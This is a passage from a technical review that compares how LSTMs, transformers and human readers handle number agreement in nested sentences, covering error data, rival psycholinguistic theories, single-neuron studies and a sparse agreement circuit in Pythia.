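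The words appeared one at a time in the middle of a screen, so participants could not look back. Each word stayed for 250 milliseconds, followed by a blank of the same length. Participants pressed a key as soon as they noticed a mistake. After the sentence, they had 1.5 seconds to choose between "correct" and "incorrect", and the screen then showed whether they were right. They did this in two sessions of about 45 minutes on different days, each starting with 40 practice sentences that used different words from the test sentences. The practice and feedback later became an issue when researchers compared people with newer models.

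Lakretz and colleagues counted an error when a participant missed a violation. Participants also rejected some acceptable sentences, but those answers don't show which verb they objected to, or whether they objected to a verb at all, so the team estimated agreement errors only from the 180 sentences with a number violation. The violation could be on either verb in nested sentences and was always on the second verb in successive ones. There are 36 combinations of sentence type, verb with the violation, and noun numbers. If the team spread the violations evenly, each participant saw five examples of each combination, which makes about 300 answers per combination over the whole group.

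As with the network, the main analysis covers only cases in which the interfering noun was plural. The results for all conditions are in an appendix.

### What the readers missed

Lakretz and colleagues show the error rates as bar charts and give p-values for the comparisons. "Mismatch" in the table means that the two subjects differ in number.

| Comparison | Italian network | People |
|---|---|---|
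| Errors in successive sentences | almost none | few |
| Mismatch raises errors in successive sentences | yes, very slightly (p < 0.001) | no in Short, unclear in Long (p = 0.06) |
| Mismatch raises errors on both verbs of nested sentences | yes (p < 0.001) | yes (p ≤ 0.003) |
| Larger rise on the inner verb, Short-Nested | yes (p < 0.001) | yes (p = 0.02) |
| Larger rise on the inner verb, Long-Nested | yes (p < 0.001) | yes (p = 0.008) |
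| Larger rise on the inner verb when its dependency is long | yes (p < 0.001) | not significant |
| Inner verb of Long-Nested, with mismatch | below chance | above chance (p = 0.028) |

The first prediction held (p = 0.008). This is the relevant p-value because Lakretz and colleagues had made no firm prediction about Short-Nested sentences, where people might have a backup mechanism for neighbouring words.

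Both p-values come from tests of whether one increase is larger than another. Suppose participants missed 10% of violations on each verb when the subjects had the same number, and a mismatch raised this to 20% on the outer verb and 40% on the inner one. The increase would be 10 percentage points on the outer verb and 30 on the inner one. Participants might remember a mistake on the outer verb better because it comes later, but that advantage should also appear when the subjects match, so comparing increases helps control for it.

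The results did not clearly support the second prediction. Participants missed more violations on the inner verb when its dependency was long, but a mismatch did not raise their errors significantly more than it did when the dependency was short. With around 300 answers per case, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it would probably have detected one as large as the network's. The network went from clearly better than chance in Short-Nested sentences to worse than chance in Long-Nested ones.

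### How much the resemblance shows

Lakretz and colleagues describe the error patterns of people and the network as remarkably similar, which seems generous. The circuit implies that accuracy on the long inner dependency should collapse, and this is the one predicted effect that the readers did not show.

They take this difference between the network and human readers seriously, and it would be large if both scores measured the same thing. A network that scores below 50% is using the number of the wrong noun. A reader who scores slightly above 50% seems to have some record of the right noun's number, or at least does not consistently follow the wrong noun.

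But 50% means different things in the two tests. The network chooses between two verb forms, so on a balanced set it would score 50% if it had no information about the subject. A reader who cannot tell whether a sentence is acceptable misses 60% of the violations if they answer "correct" 60% of the time, while a more suspicious reader who also cannot tell might miss only 40%. The participants had some reason to be suspicious, because the description of the materials implies that between half and two thirds of the sentences contained a mistake.

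Researchers usually deal with this by also counting false alarms, the acceptable sentences that a participant rejects. A standard measure is

$$d' = z(\text{violations detected}) - z(\text{false alarms})$$

where $z$ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Readers who detect 55% of the violations and reject 20% of the acceptable sentences have a $d'$ of about 0.97, so they can tell the two apart fairly well. If they reject 55% of the acceptable sentences too, $d'$ is zero. Lakretz and colleagues plot the errors on acceptable sentences separately and do not combine them with the missed violations, so the result of p = 0.028 could make the readers look either better or worse than they were.

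The margin was probably narrow in any case. If the 300 or so answers were independent of one another, a p-value of 0.028 would mean that readers detected about 56% of the violations. But answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the real figure may be further from 50%. The comparison between the inner and the outer verb is safer, since a general tendency to answer "correct" affects both verbs.

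The network's score exaggerates the contrast in another way, because a narrow preference for the wrong form counts as a complete error. Suppose a network gives the correct form a share of 0.45 in 60% of sentences and 0.95 in the other 40%. Its accuracy is 40%, which is below chance, but the correct form's average share is 0.65. In *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, Arehalli and Linzen (2024) use these shares as the rates at which a model would produce each form. The hypothetical network is above chance by that measure, but nobody has reported whether the Italian network would be.

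Arehalli and Linzen also compared such networks with people more broadly, by simulating six published experiments on agreement errors. They trained five LSTMs of the same size as Gulordava's on the same 80 million words of Wikipedia, plus about a million words of news. The networks reproduced the stronger effect of plural attractors and an asymmetry in reading, in which an attractor makes an ungrammatical verb seem acceptable but does not make a grammatical one seem wrong. They did not reproduce the effect of syntactic distance, in which people make more errors when the attractor is closer to the subject in the sentence's structure. They also did not reproduce the effect of meaning on number, as when a singular noun such as "gang" refers to several people acting separately.

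The missing effect of syntactic distance complicates the comparison with human readers, since nested sentences are hard because of their structure. The networks also made more errors than people overall. When Arehalli and Linzen trained networks to predict grammatical labels as well as words, the errors became more human-like in some experiments but not in others. A network can therefore match people on one pattern without processing sentences as they do, and this may be true of the inner verb.

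The network's more limited experience of language may explain some of the gap between it and human readers. Lakretz and colleagues argue that its 80 million words exceed what a child hears in three years, which they put at under 30 million. But their participants were about 23 years old and, at the same rate, would have heard over 200 million words, not counting anything they had read. Long nested dependencies are rare in the ordinary language people encounter, though, as well as in the network's training text.

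Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference between the network and people could be how many long-range dependencies they can handle. The network can handle one and fails on two, while people may handle two and fail on three. The researchers say this needs further experiments. This suggestion also fits poorly with another paper by some of them, which uses the circuit to explain the best-known failure of human readers.

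### Why people can't read a triple nest

"The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away" is grammatical, but most readers struggle to work out who did what. They have no trouble with "The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away", which has almost the same meaning. Lakretz, Dehaene and King propose that readers fail on the first sentence because the brain, like the network, has few units for long-range dependencies. The circuit has no unit left to link "cat" to "chased".

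An older explanation, Edward Gibson's dependency locality theory, also predicts difficulty at this verb. As Lakretz, Dehaene and King present it, a reader who reaches a verb has to connect it to the nouns that belong with it. The theory measures the difficulty of each connection by the number of new discourse referents introduced after the noun, up to and including the verb. A discourse referent is a thing or an event, so nouns and tensed verbs both count.

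| Verb | Link to its subject | Link to its object | Total cost | Mechanism in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bit | 1 (bit) | 2 (mouse, bit) | 3 | short-range units |
| chased | 3 (mouse, bit, chased) | 4 (cat, mouse, bit, chased) | 7 | none |
| ran | 5 (cat, mouse, bit, chased, ran) | – | 5 | long-range units |

In the theory, the cost is energy, which equals memory multiplied by time. If the available memory is fixed, a verb with a higher cost takes longer, and at some point the reader runs out of resources. Reading should therefore break down at "chased", where the cost is highest. In the easy version of the sentence, each verb's subject is nearby and each of the three costs is only 1.

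English speakers tend to accept "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack", even though it has three subjects and only two verbs. The verb for "nurse", the middle subject, is missing. If readers have already lost the link between "nurse" and its verb, they may not notice. This illusion supports the idea that the middle verb is special, but it fits both explanations, so it does not help to choose between them.

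Comparing the first and last verbs could better distinguish the circuit's predictions from Gibson's. Gibson's theory predicts that "ran" is harder than "bit", because five referents separate "dog" from its verb. In the circuit, the link from "dog" to "ran" is the best protected of the three, so distance should have little effect on it. One could test this by putting number violations on each of the three verbs in turn. Lakretz, Dehaene and King predict that people will miss the most violations on the middle verb and fewer on the other two, as networks trained on artificial nested structures did.

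A more basic problem with the circuit explanation is that grammatical number plays no part in the sentence it is meant to explain. All three nouns are singular, so the network would pick the right form for "chased" even if it used the number of "dog". The past-tense verbs would also look the same with plural subjects. Readers fail because they cannot tell that the cat did the chasing, and remembering that the subject is singular would not help them work that out.

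To cover this case, the brain would need a similar bottleneck for the link between a noun and its verb, as well as for the noun's number. Unit 1150, the English network's syntax unit, is a better model of that bottleneck than units 776 and 988, because it tracks an unfinished subject-verb link regardless of number. In their comparison of theories, Lakretz, Dehaene and King name specialized syntax units as the limited resource. They also say that all their evidence comes from agreement, which offers only a narrow view of how sentences work. The evidence that the network depends on unit 1150 is also weaker than the evidence that it depends on its number units.

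The two papers also disagree about how many long-range dependencies people can handle. Lakretz, Dehaene and King count two in the triple nest ("dog" with "ran" and "cat" with "chased"), plus one short dependency. Long-Nested sentences also have two long-range dependencies. If people can handle two, as the Italian study suggests, they should be able to handle the triple nest. If they can handle only one, they should have done as badly as the network on the inner verb of Long-Nested sentences. A limit on the number of subjects still without a verb would separate the two cases, since the triple nest reaches three after "mouse" and the Long-Nested sentence never has more than two. But the circuit's limit is different, because a short dependency takes up no long-range units.

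Sentences with the same number of long-range dependencies are also not equally hard for people. Gibson found that sentences like "The fact that the employee who the manager hired stole supplies worried the executive" are easier than triple nests of relative clauses. Lakretz, Dehaene and King acknowledge that the circuit does not predict this difference, because both kinds have two long-range dependencies. Gibson's rule gives the middle verb, "stole", a difficulty score of only 3, because its object, "supplies", comes after it. The highest score is 6, at "worried", compared with 7 at "chased" in the triple nest. The rule therefore correctly predicts which kind is easier, but the difference between the peaks is small.

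Readers also do better when the innermost subject is a pronoun, as in "the dog that the cat that she fed chased ran away". Lakretz, Dehaene and King cite this as evidence against Gibson's theory, which they say depends only on distance. But by the definition they give, only new referents add to the cost, and "she" normally refers to someone already known. Not counting "she" lowers the three costs from 3, 7 and 5 to 2, 5 and 4, so the theory can explain why a pronoun helps.

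In the Italian experiment, the same counting rule gives both verbs a difficulty score of 3 in Short-Nested sentences. In Long-Nested sentences, it gives the inner verb 5 and the outer verb 4. Gibson's theory therefore also predicts that the inner verb is harder in Long-Nested sentences, without assuming any specialized units. But it ignores whether nouns are singular or plural, so unlike the circuit, it cannot explain why readers made more errors when the two subjects differed in number.

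### Retrieval, surprisal and the timing of errors

In the circuit, the error happens before the verb appears. The network has the wrong grammatical number in memory, so it predicts the wrong verb form. In Lewis and Vasishth's retrieval theory, the error happens after the verb appears. According to the two Lakretz papers, the theory treats the unfinished sentence as a set of separate items in memory, each with features such as number. Every new word triggers a search for the item it belongs with. The search uses features rather than position, so it can retrieve a similar item by mistake.

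In a version of this theory, readers search for a noun's number only when a verb surprises them. For example, in "i fratelli che lo studente accolgono" ("the brothers that the student welcome"), the reader expects a singular verb after "lo studente" but gets a plural one. The reader then searches for a plural subject, finds "i fratelli", and accepts the ungrammatical verb, even though they stored the number of "lo studente" correctly.

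This explains the effect of mismatched subjects in the Italian experiment just as well as the circuit does. Retrieval theory also offers a reason why the inner verb is harder. At that verb, the reader has to do an extra search to connect "che" ("that") with the noun it stands for, and simulations based on the theory predict longer processing times on inner verbs than on outer ones. Lakretz and colleagues point out that nobody has converted those times into predicted error rates.

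Sentences with a correct verb would better distinguish the two accounts. If the verb matches the reader's expectation, the reader does not search for a repair, so an attractor should not interfere. *An ERP Study on Attraction Effects in Advanced L2 Learners* fits this pattern.

In that ERP study, researchers recorded electrical responses from the scalps of native speakers and advanced learners as they read. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the verb, the attractor's number significantly affected the response when the verb was ungrammatical (p < 0.001) but not when it was grammatical (p = 0.661).

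This does not settle the matter in favour of retrieval, because Arehalli and Linzen's LSTMs show a similar asymmetry without searching memory after the verb. They estimated reading times from surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{previous words})$$

The logarithm in surprisal may be enough to produce the asymmetry. For example, an attractor might lower the probability of the correct verb from 0.9 to 0.8 and raise that of the wrong verb from 0.1 to 0.2. The surprisal of the correct verb would then rise by only 0.17 bits, from 0.15 to 0.32, while that of the wrong verb would fall by 1 bit, from 3.32 to 2.32. The attractor shifts both probabilities by the same amount, but a reader would notice the change mainly on the wrong verb.

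Surprisal is also the basis of a separate explanation by Hale and Levy, in which nested sentences are hard because they are rare. In an example from Lakretz, Dehaene and King, the grammatical rule that places one clause inside another has a probability of 0.1. Each use of the rule then adds about 3.3 bits of surprisal, so two levels of nesting add about 6.6 bits.

This explanation predicts difficulty in the wrong place. Readers learn that a clause is nested when they reach its first noun phrase, "the cat" or "the mouse", so the surprise should come there. After three subjects, a reader with a perfect memory would expect three verbs and not be surprised by "chased". But in reading experiments, people slow down at the verb of a relative clause like "that the cat chased". Rarity can still matter indirectly, as it does in the network, where training did little to favor a second memory for number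 because nested clauses were rare.

An older group of theories holds that an attractor's number moves up through the sentence's structure and overwrites the subject's. The Italian results are hard for these theories to explain. The noun that interferes with the inner verb is the outer subject, which is higher in the structure, so its number would have to move down. It is also structurally far from the inner subject, which should make errors rare. But Lakretz and colleagues found more errors on the inner verb than an earlier Italian study had found with attractors in prepositional phrases.

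The remaining accounts differ most clearly in what should make a nested sentence easier:

| Account | Source of the error | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | wrong number in memory before the verb | subjects with the same number |
| Dependency locality | too many referents between a verb and its nouns | fewer new nouns and verbs in between |
| Retrieval | search after the verb finds the wrong noun | subjects that are less alike |
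| Surprisal | rare structure | more experience with nested sentences |

The first and third rows conflict. If retrieval depends on similarity, two subjects of different number should be easier to tell apart in an acceptable sentence, so a mismatch should help or at least do no harm. In the circuit, a mismatch causes errors whether or not the sentence is acceptable. Making one subject inanimate should help retrieval but have no effect on units that store only number. An experiment could test these predictions by varying number and animacy separately in acceptable nested sentences and measuring reading times at each verb. The Italian experiment cannot test them because its analysis uses only sentences with a violation.

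### Looking for number cells in the brain

Lakretz, Dehaene and King also predict that the brain has separate long-range and short-range number cells, with the long-range ones concentrated in small regions at a high level of language processing. They expect other regions, which track sentence structure, to stay active from a subject to its verb, as unit 1150 does, and to influence the long-range cells but not the short-range ones.

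"Cells" here means large groups of neurons. The brain has far more neurons than the network has units, and a unit's output is closer to the average firing rate of a population than to that of a single neuron. Lakretz, Dehaene and King estimate that one unit might correspond to more than a million neurons. They do not claim that a single neuron stores "plural", so failing to find one would not refute them.

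Researchers disagree about whether the brain keeps grammar in a small region. Lakretz and colleagues describe a 1999 imaging study that linked a grammatical task and a task about meaning to different parts of the left frontal lobe. A 2019 attempt to replicate it failed, and other recent imaging work suggests that the two kinds of processing overlap. The network shows that a system can predict words while keeping number separate from meaning, but the brain may work differently.

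There is some evidence against short-range number cells in people. Zacharopoulos, Dehaene and Lakretz (2022) compared language models with people. They recorded the people's brain activity with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The test sentences violated expectations based on either the sequence of words or the structure of the sentence. The models responded to both kinds of violation, but people responded only to the structural kind. If people had cells that simply tracked the last noun, they would probably have shown some response to the sequence violations too. However, this result comes from a conference abstract, and recordings made outside the head could miss a small group of cells. People also make attraction errors, so nearby nouns must affect them somehow, perhaps through retrieval.

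Recording single neurons is a more direct method. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in patients' brains for medical reasons, and researchers can then record individual neurons while the patients listen, read or speak. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) used such recordings to study meaning, not grammatical number, in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*.

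*Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, reports neurons in the frontal and temporal lobes that represented grammatical relationships between words or their parts of speech, and others that followed phrases and higher-level structure. The second group is at least loosely similar to a syntax unit. But the patients were producing sentences rather than reading them, and the abstract describes no test of whether neurons hold a subject's number until the verb. MGRI's summary of the study, *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech*, adds that the neurons were widely distributed, with the strongest responses in the left hemisphere. This finding covers many features of language together, so it neither supports nor rules out a small region for number.

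The most suitable data may come from *Modality-Specific and Amodal Language Processing by Single Neurons*, a preprint published with its reviews in *eLife*. The researchers recorded more than a thousand neurons in 21 patients who read and listened to sentences. According to one reviewer, the sentences appear to be balanced for the subject's number, so they should allow a comparison of singular and plural subjects. Another reviewer objected that the paper shows results for only one such contrast, length, and describes only a few hand-picked neurons.

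None of these recordings tests the conjecture, and no other study published by October 2026 appears to. A proper test would follow the same populations of neurons word by word through sentences like "the boys near the car greet". Researchers could train a classifier on the activity at "boys" and apply it at "car", as they did with the English network. A long-range population should still signal a plural there, while a short-range one should have switched to the singular. In "the boy that the farmers near the father watch knows", the long-range population should signal the number of "boy" just before "watch". If it signalled the number of "farmers" instead, and returned to that of "boy" before "knows", the brain would have a way to restore the first subject's number that the English and Italian networks lack.

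## Nested agreement and sparse number circuits in transformers

A transformer keeps a separate list of values for every word it has read, rather than passing a cell state from word to word, and revises these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one word's position to another's, and a block of ordinary neurons then processes each position separately. When the model predicts the verb after "the boys near the car", a head at "car" can copy the grammatical number of "boys" directly from that word's position. The model therefore doesn't need a unit to store "plural" while it processes "near the car", or a gate to keep out the singular of "car".

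### What attention should change

The output of an attention head at word $t$ is a weighted average over the words so far:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Here $v_s$ is what the head reads from word $s$. The weights $a_{t,s}$ are positive, sum to 1, and depend on how well the contents of positions $t$ and $s$ match.

Suppose an attention head reads +1 from a plural noun, −1 from a singular one and 0 from everything else. With a weight of 0.8 on "boys" and 0.2 on "car", its output is +0.6, which favours "greet". In the nested opening "the boy that the farmers near the father", the next verb must agree with "farmers". The numbers of all three nouns are still available at "father", but the wrong weights can produce an error. Weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 on "boy", "farmers" and "father" give −0.4, which favours the incorrect "watches". Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give +0.2,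 which favours the correct "watch".

If this picture is correct, transformers should not share the LSTM's capacity limit. Lakretz and colleagues predicted that the LSTM would fail on the inner verb because the outer subject's number fills the few units available, and a transformer has no equivalent units to fill. It still has to use sentence structure to find the right noun, a problem like the one unit 1150 seems to help with in the LSTM. Its errors should come from reading the number of the wrong noun, much as in the retrieval theory of human reading. A transformer could also still have a default number, because the default seems to come from word frequencies in the training text. There is less reason to expect a sparse code, at least if gates made the LSTM's code sparse.

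### Eight transformers on nested sentences

In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) extended their English study to eight transformers. Four were versions of GPT-2, which processes text from left to right. Two were versions of RoBERTa, a masked model that fills in missing words and processes its whole input at once. The other two were Italian models.

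On Short-Nested sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are", the English transformers made almost no errors on the inner verb. GPT-2 XL, the largest, was also close to perfect on the outer verb. The smaller versions had error rates of up to 20% on the outer verb when the two subjects differed in number. All the transformers did better than the English LSTM.

Adding three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", made all four GPT-2 models fall below chance on the inner verb in the PSP condition ("the keys that the man near the cabinets"), although they stayed above chance on the outer verb. The two RoBERTa models fell below chance in both PSP and SPS.

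The Italian models performed too poorly to add much evidence. Even in Short-Nested sentences, they scored below chance on the outer verb when the subjects differed in number, and Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the models had too little training. This leaves a gap in the comparison with humans, because the human data are in Italian and the transformers that performed well are English.

The transformers' failure on PSP weakens one argument about the LSTM. If a network without the bottleneck also fails on the long inner dependency, the failure alone is weak evidence for a bottleneck. The ablations and gate plots still support the LSTM case. No comparable analysis of the transformers existed in 2022, and Lakretz and colleagues leave open whether the transformers use a strategy like the LSTM's.

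The English LSTM was below chance in both SPS and PSP, while GPT-2 failed only in PSP. A preference for plural verb forms in GPT-2 would explain this difference, because the correct inner verb is plural in SPS and singular in PSP. The GPT-2 models did make more errors on singular verbs overall. But such a preference does not explain why RoBERTa failed in both conditions.

### Practice for people, none for the models

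Lampinen objected that the comparison with people was unfair because the Italian participants had instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were given only the beginning of a sentence. The models were also trained on varied internet text, including careless forum posts, so the beginning of a sentence alone gives little indication that the rest will be grammatical.

To make the test fairer, Lampinen put a few grammatical sentences in front of each test sentence. The main model was Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion parameters. Two-sentence prompts contained only short nested examples, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." Eight-sentence prompts mixed simple and nested examples and included one or two long nested ones, but never from the PSP condition. There were three prompts of each length, and none shared nouns or verbs with the test.

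The table gives the percentage of errors on the inner verb of Long-Nested sentences, with 512 sentences per condition. The last column, from Lampinen's reanalysis of the Italian experiment, shows how often participants missed the violation the first time they encountered it after practice.

| Condition | Chinchilla, no prompt | Two sentences | Eight sentences | People, first encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
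| SSS | 25.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 14.5 |
| SSP | 72.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 32.7 |
| SPP | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 40.0 |
| SPS | 14.9 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 27.3 |
| PPP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.9 |
| PPS | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 20.0 |
| PSS | 40.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 61.8 |
| PSP | 91.8 | 19.2 | 15.8 | 53.7 |

In PSP, two sentences of context reduced the error rate from 91.8% to 19.2%. The paper's table lists 15.8% for PSP with eight sentences, although a caption puts all the eight-sentence results below 10%. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters had error rates in PSP of 24.6% with two sentences and 21.6% with eight. In the hard conditions, both models did better than the participants did on their first attempts and on average over the whole experiment.

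A prompt does not change a model's weights or add memory units. The number of the inner subject must therefore have been available to Chinchilla even without a prompt, but the model failed to use it. This failure differs from the capacity limit proposed for the LSTM. However, neither study tested the LSTM with a prompt, so some of its errors might also disappear with one.

### What the prompt changes

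Without a prompt, Chinchilla is strongly biased toward plural verbs. It makes errors on 25.3% of sentences when every noun is singular (SSS) and on none when every noun is plural (PPP). Lampinen suggests that such a fixed bias reduces accuracy most where the evidence for the right verb is weak. This could explain why the models need context only for the difficult conditions.

Could the prompt simply have cancelled the preference? If it had only pushed the model towards singular verbs, errors on plural verbs should have increased. On the inner verb they decreased, from 14.9% to 3.6% in SPS. The outer verb looks more like a trade-off:

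| Outer verb | No prompt | Eight sentences |
|---|---|---|
| SSS | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| SSP | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| SPP | 76.4 | 8.8 |
| SPS | 74.6 | 8.6 |
| PPP, PPS | 0 | 0 |
| PSS | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| PSP | 3.7 | 21.3 |

Errors on singular outer verbs fell sharply, but errors on plural ones rose in PSS and PSP. The prompt therefore seems both to weaken the preference for plurals and to improve the model's use of the subject. Averaged over the eight conditions, errors on the outer verb fell from 27% to 8%.

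The first column also shows that, without a prompt, Chinchilla was far below chance on the outer verb whenever a singular outer subject met a plural inner one. Lampinen describes models as consistently better than chance at this verb, which is true only with a prompt. The much smaller GPT-2 models were above chance on it. It would be odd if Chinchilla were worse at grammar than GPT-2, so this result supports the complaint that a score obtained without a prompt is a poor measure of what a large model can do.

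Further experiments tested what the context contributes. Instructions like those for a human study made little difference. An introduction that attributed the sentences to Noam Chomsky reduced errors in every condition but left performance on PSP worse than chance. Eight sentences without nesting were enough to beat the human result in PSP, and replacing them one by one with nested examples brought a small further improvement each time. Practice with nesting is therefore only a minor part of the effect. Lampinen thinks the prompt mainly signals that grammatical sentences with several nouns and verbs will follow.

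The choice of examples matters, however. When Lampinen shuffled the sentences among the three prompts, one of the new prompts happened to contain mostly sentences with a singular outer and a plural inner subject. With that prompt, Chinchilla made noticeably more errors on sentences with the opposite pattern. With a prompt of one simple sentence and one short nested sentence, its error rate in PSP was about the same as people's. So the best results depend on balanced prompts, although the participants' practice sentences were also balanced.

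Lampinen also made the test harder in two ways, keeping the eight-sentence prompts. The first change added two plural phrases just before the inner verb, such as "by the bushes in the woods". The error rate rose only from 15.8% to 19.5% in PSP and stayed at about 4.5% in SSS. A model that followed the last noun would have got nearly all of these SSS sentences wrong. The second change added another level of nesting, as in "The people whom the actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts know". In the hardest condition, errors on "interrupts" rose to 38.7%. Extra depth hurts the model much more than extra distance, as we would expect if it has difficulty choosing among several subjects.

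### First encounters in the human data

The participants missed 53.7% of PSP violations on the inner verb at their first encounter and 61.8% of PSS violations. Their practice sentences had included no PSP violations, so this was their first attempt at that case. The odds of an error tended to fall by about a fifth with each of the five encounters, but the trend was not quite significant (p = 0.063).

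Only 55 participants completed the experiment, so each percentage in the last column of the first table has a standard error of up to about 7 points. As with the original human results, a score of 50% is not a reliable sign of guessing. The reanalysis shows that the evidence for people's success on PSP sentences comes partly from later encounters, after practice and feedback, but it does not show that people fail on these sentences.

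The table contains a more interesting difference, which neither paper discusses. The next comparison gives the increase in average error rate, in percentage points, from conditions in which a noun matches the inner subject in number to those in which it does not.

| Noun with the other number | People, first encounter | Chinchilla, no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Outer subject | +26 | +10 |
| Third noun | +2 | +30 |

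People's errors came mainly from the outer subject, and Chinchilla's from the noun next to the verb. The outer subject's effect on people is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be noise, although the difference in language and task may have contributed. On this point, people's errors fit the LSTM account better than the transformer's do. A model can therefore have a similar error rate to people without making the same errors for the same reasons.

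Lampinen acknowledges that the comparison is still unequal. The participants read Italian and could report a violation up to the end of the sentence, while the models had to choose an English verb immediately. It is also unclear whether a model could do this after reading only as much text as a human does. The smallest model in the study was larger than any version of GPT-2, and larger models usually benefit more from prompts, so GPT-2's failure may have a different cause from Chinchilla's.

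Chinchilla learned to handle nested sentences with a plural first noun, although such sentences seem to be very rare in its training text. Lampinen searched the web portion of that text for a pattern that covers long nested sentences with four common prepositions, and found 181 matches. In the 50 that he checked, the first noun was always singular, mostly because the sentence began with "The fact that the". Of the 43 that were really nested, at least seven contained a clear grammatical error. If rarity is the reason the LSTM never developed a second memory for number, it did not have the same effect on this transformer.

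### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

The more recent studies below look inside transformers. They do not test the inner verb of a long nested sentence, but they are more useful for the question of sparsity. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traced agreement in pythia-1b, a transformer with 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 neurons. The developers of the Pythia family saved copies of the models throughout training, so researchers can study how a circuit develops.

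The test sentences resemble NounPP, for example "The guard near the doctors". They come in pairs that differ only in the number of the subject. The team measured the average log odds of the correct verb against the wrong one, which they call the agreement gap $G$. They then intervened on a group of neurons and heads in two ways:

- To test whether the model needs the group, they replaced its activity with the average over many sentences.
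- To test whether the group can control the verb, they replaced its activity with the values from the other sentence of the pair.

The second test was missing for unit 815 in the Italian network. Both tests use the size of the gap, which is more sensitive than accuracy.

The final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head, head 7 of layer 13. In the intact model, the gap is 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1 for the correct verb. With the circuit at its average values, the gap is 0.76, or about 2 to 1. The loss as a share of the original gap is

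$$\frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 78\%$$

With the values from the other sentence, the gap becomes −2.29, so the model favours the wrong verb by about 10 to 1. A complete reversal would bring the gap to −3.48, and the circuit produces 83% of that change. Yao and colleagues also intervened on the head and all the neurons in the layers and positions from which they had drawn the circuit, about 6,000 times as many neurons. This raised the two figures only to 83% and 88%.

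The circuit does in three stages what the LSTM does over time. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns, and weakly, to about the same degree, to singular nouns and words that are not nouns. The head carries this signal to the last word before the verb, where eight neurons in the final two layers help turn it into a choice of verb. Some of these eight work against the correct form, but Yao and colleagues kept them in the circuit because they contribute to the model's behavior.

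The ten plural detectors resemble unit 776 and the uni-polar units in 12 of the 20 Italian networks, so very different networks seem to learn this solution.

The head encodes number even more simply. Its output at each position is a list of 256 values, and Yao and colleagues searched this space for the direction that matters most for number. They found that a single direction accounts for nearly all of the head's effect on the verb, so the head in effect passes on one value, as in the invented example with +1 and −1.

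However, it takes only part of this value directly from the subject. By the end of training, its link to the preposition has about half the effect of its link to the subject. Earlier layers must therefore have passed some information about the subject's number to the preposition, so even a transformer does not rely entirely on a direct link to the subject.

The circuit also works on simple sentences, two kinds of relative clause and 80 examples from Wikipedia, with the first measure between 67% and 86% and the second between 78% and 89%. But it failed when an adverb followed the second noun, as in "The guard near the doctors often", perhaps because the eight neurons before the verb are tuned to positions where the last word is a noun. Adding an adverb in the same place made the task easier for the English LSTM.

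The relative clauses do not test nested agreement, because the inner verb is always in the past tense, as in "The guard that the doctor liked", and "liked" has the same form for singular and plural subjects. So we know this circuit can carry the outer subject's number across a clause, but not how it would handle two subjects that each need a present-tense verb.

Yao and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole mechanism. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number. They left out the first layer's neurons at the subject, which may be where the model first detects that a noun is plural, because averaging those neurons damaged its predictions too much. They also built the circuit partly by hand, starting from 21 promising neurons and removing three that made little difference, which left 18 that form one good circuit but are not all the neurons involved.

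### The circuit shrinks after the model has learned agreement

For each saved copy of the model, Yao and colleagues estimated how many neurons at the subject they needed to reach 50% on both measures. The table shows the lower of the two percentages for the leading head.

| Training step | Neurons at the subject | Leading head |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | layer 15, head 7 (49%) |
| 5,000 | 83 | layer 15, head 7 (51%) |
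| 8,000 | 42 | layer 15, head 7 (43%) |
| 18,000 | 21 | layer 13, head 7 (41%) |
| 50,000 | 41 | layer 13, head 7 (55%) |
| 143,000 | 31 | layer 13, head 7 (67%) |

The model had learned the task by step 2,000, when it got both sentences right in 99.0% of pairs, compared with 94.8% at the end of training. Between those two points, the number of neurons fell by more than 90% and a different head replaced the earlier one. The decline was not perfectly steady, but the counts are rough because the team tested only powers of two and estimated the values in between.

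They repeated the analysis on ten training runs of a smaller model, pythia-410m. In the eight ordinary runs, the count fell from 345–766 neurons at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end. The other two had sudden setbacks in training, and their counts jumped at the same moments. One recovered and ended with 30 neurons, while the other ended with 255. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs.

In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) study training before step 2,000. They tested the same family of models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, on sentences with prepositional phrases. Average accuracy rises fairly smoothly, but accuracy in individual conditions does not. At first, the models prefer the more frequent form of each verb, "is" over "are" but "admire" over "admires". Between about steps 128 and 512, they begin to make the verb agree with the noun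 just before it, so accuracy rises in some conditions and falls in others. After that, accuracy improves in all conditions.

In the middle phase, the network behaves as if it has short-range number units but no long-range ones yet. The first phase shows that the preferred number can depend on the verb. This fits the idea that the LSTM has a default number because its output constants favour "greet" simply for being the common form. The study measured only behaviour, so it does not show whether any neurons resemble the LSTM's short-range units.

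### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

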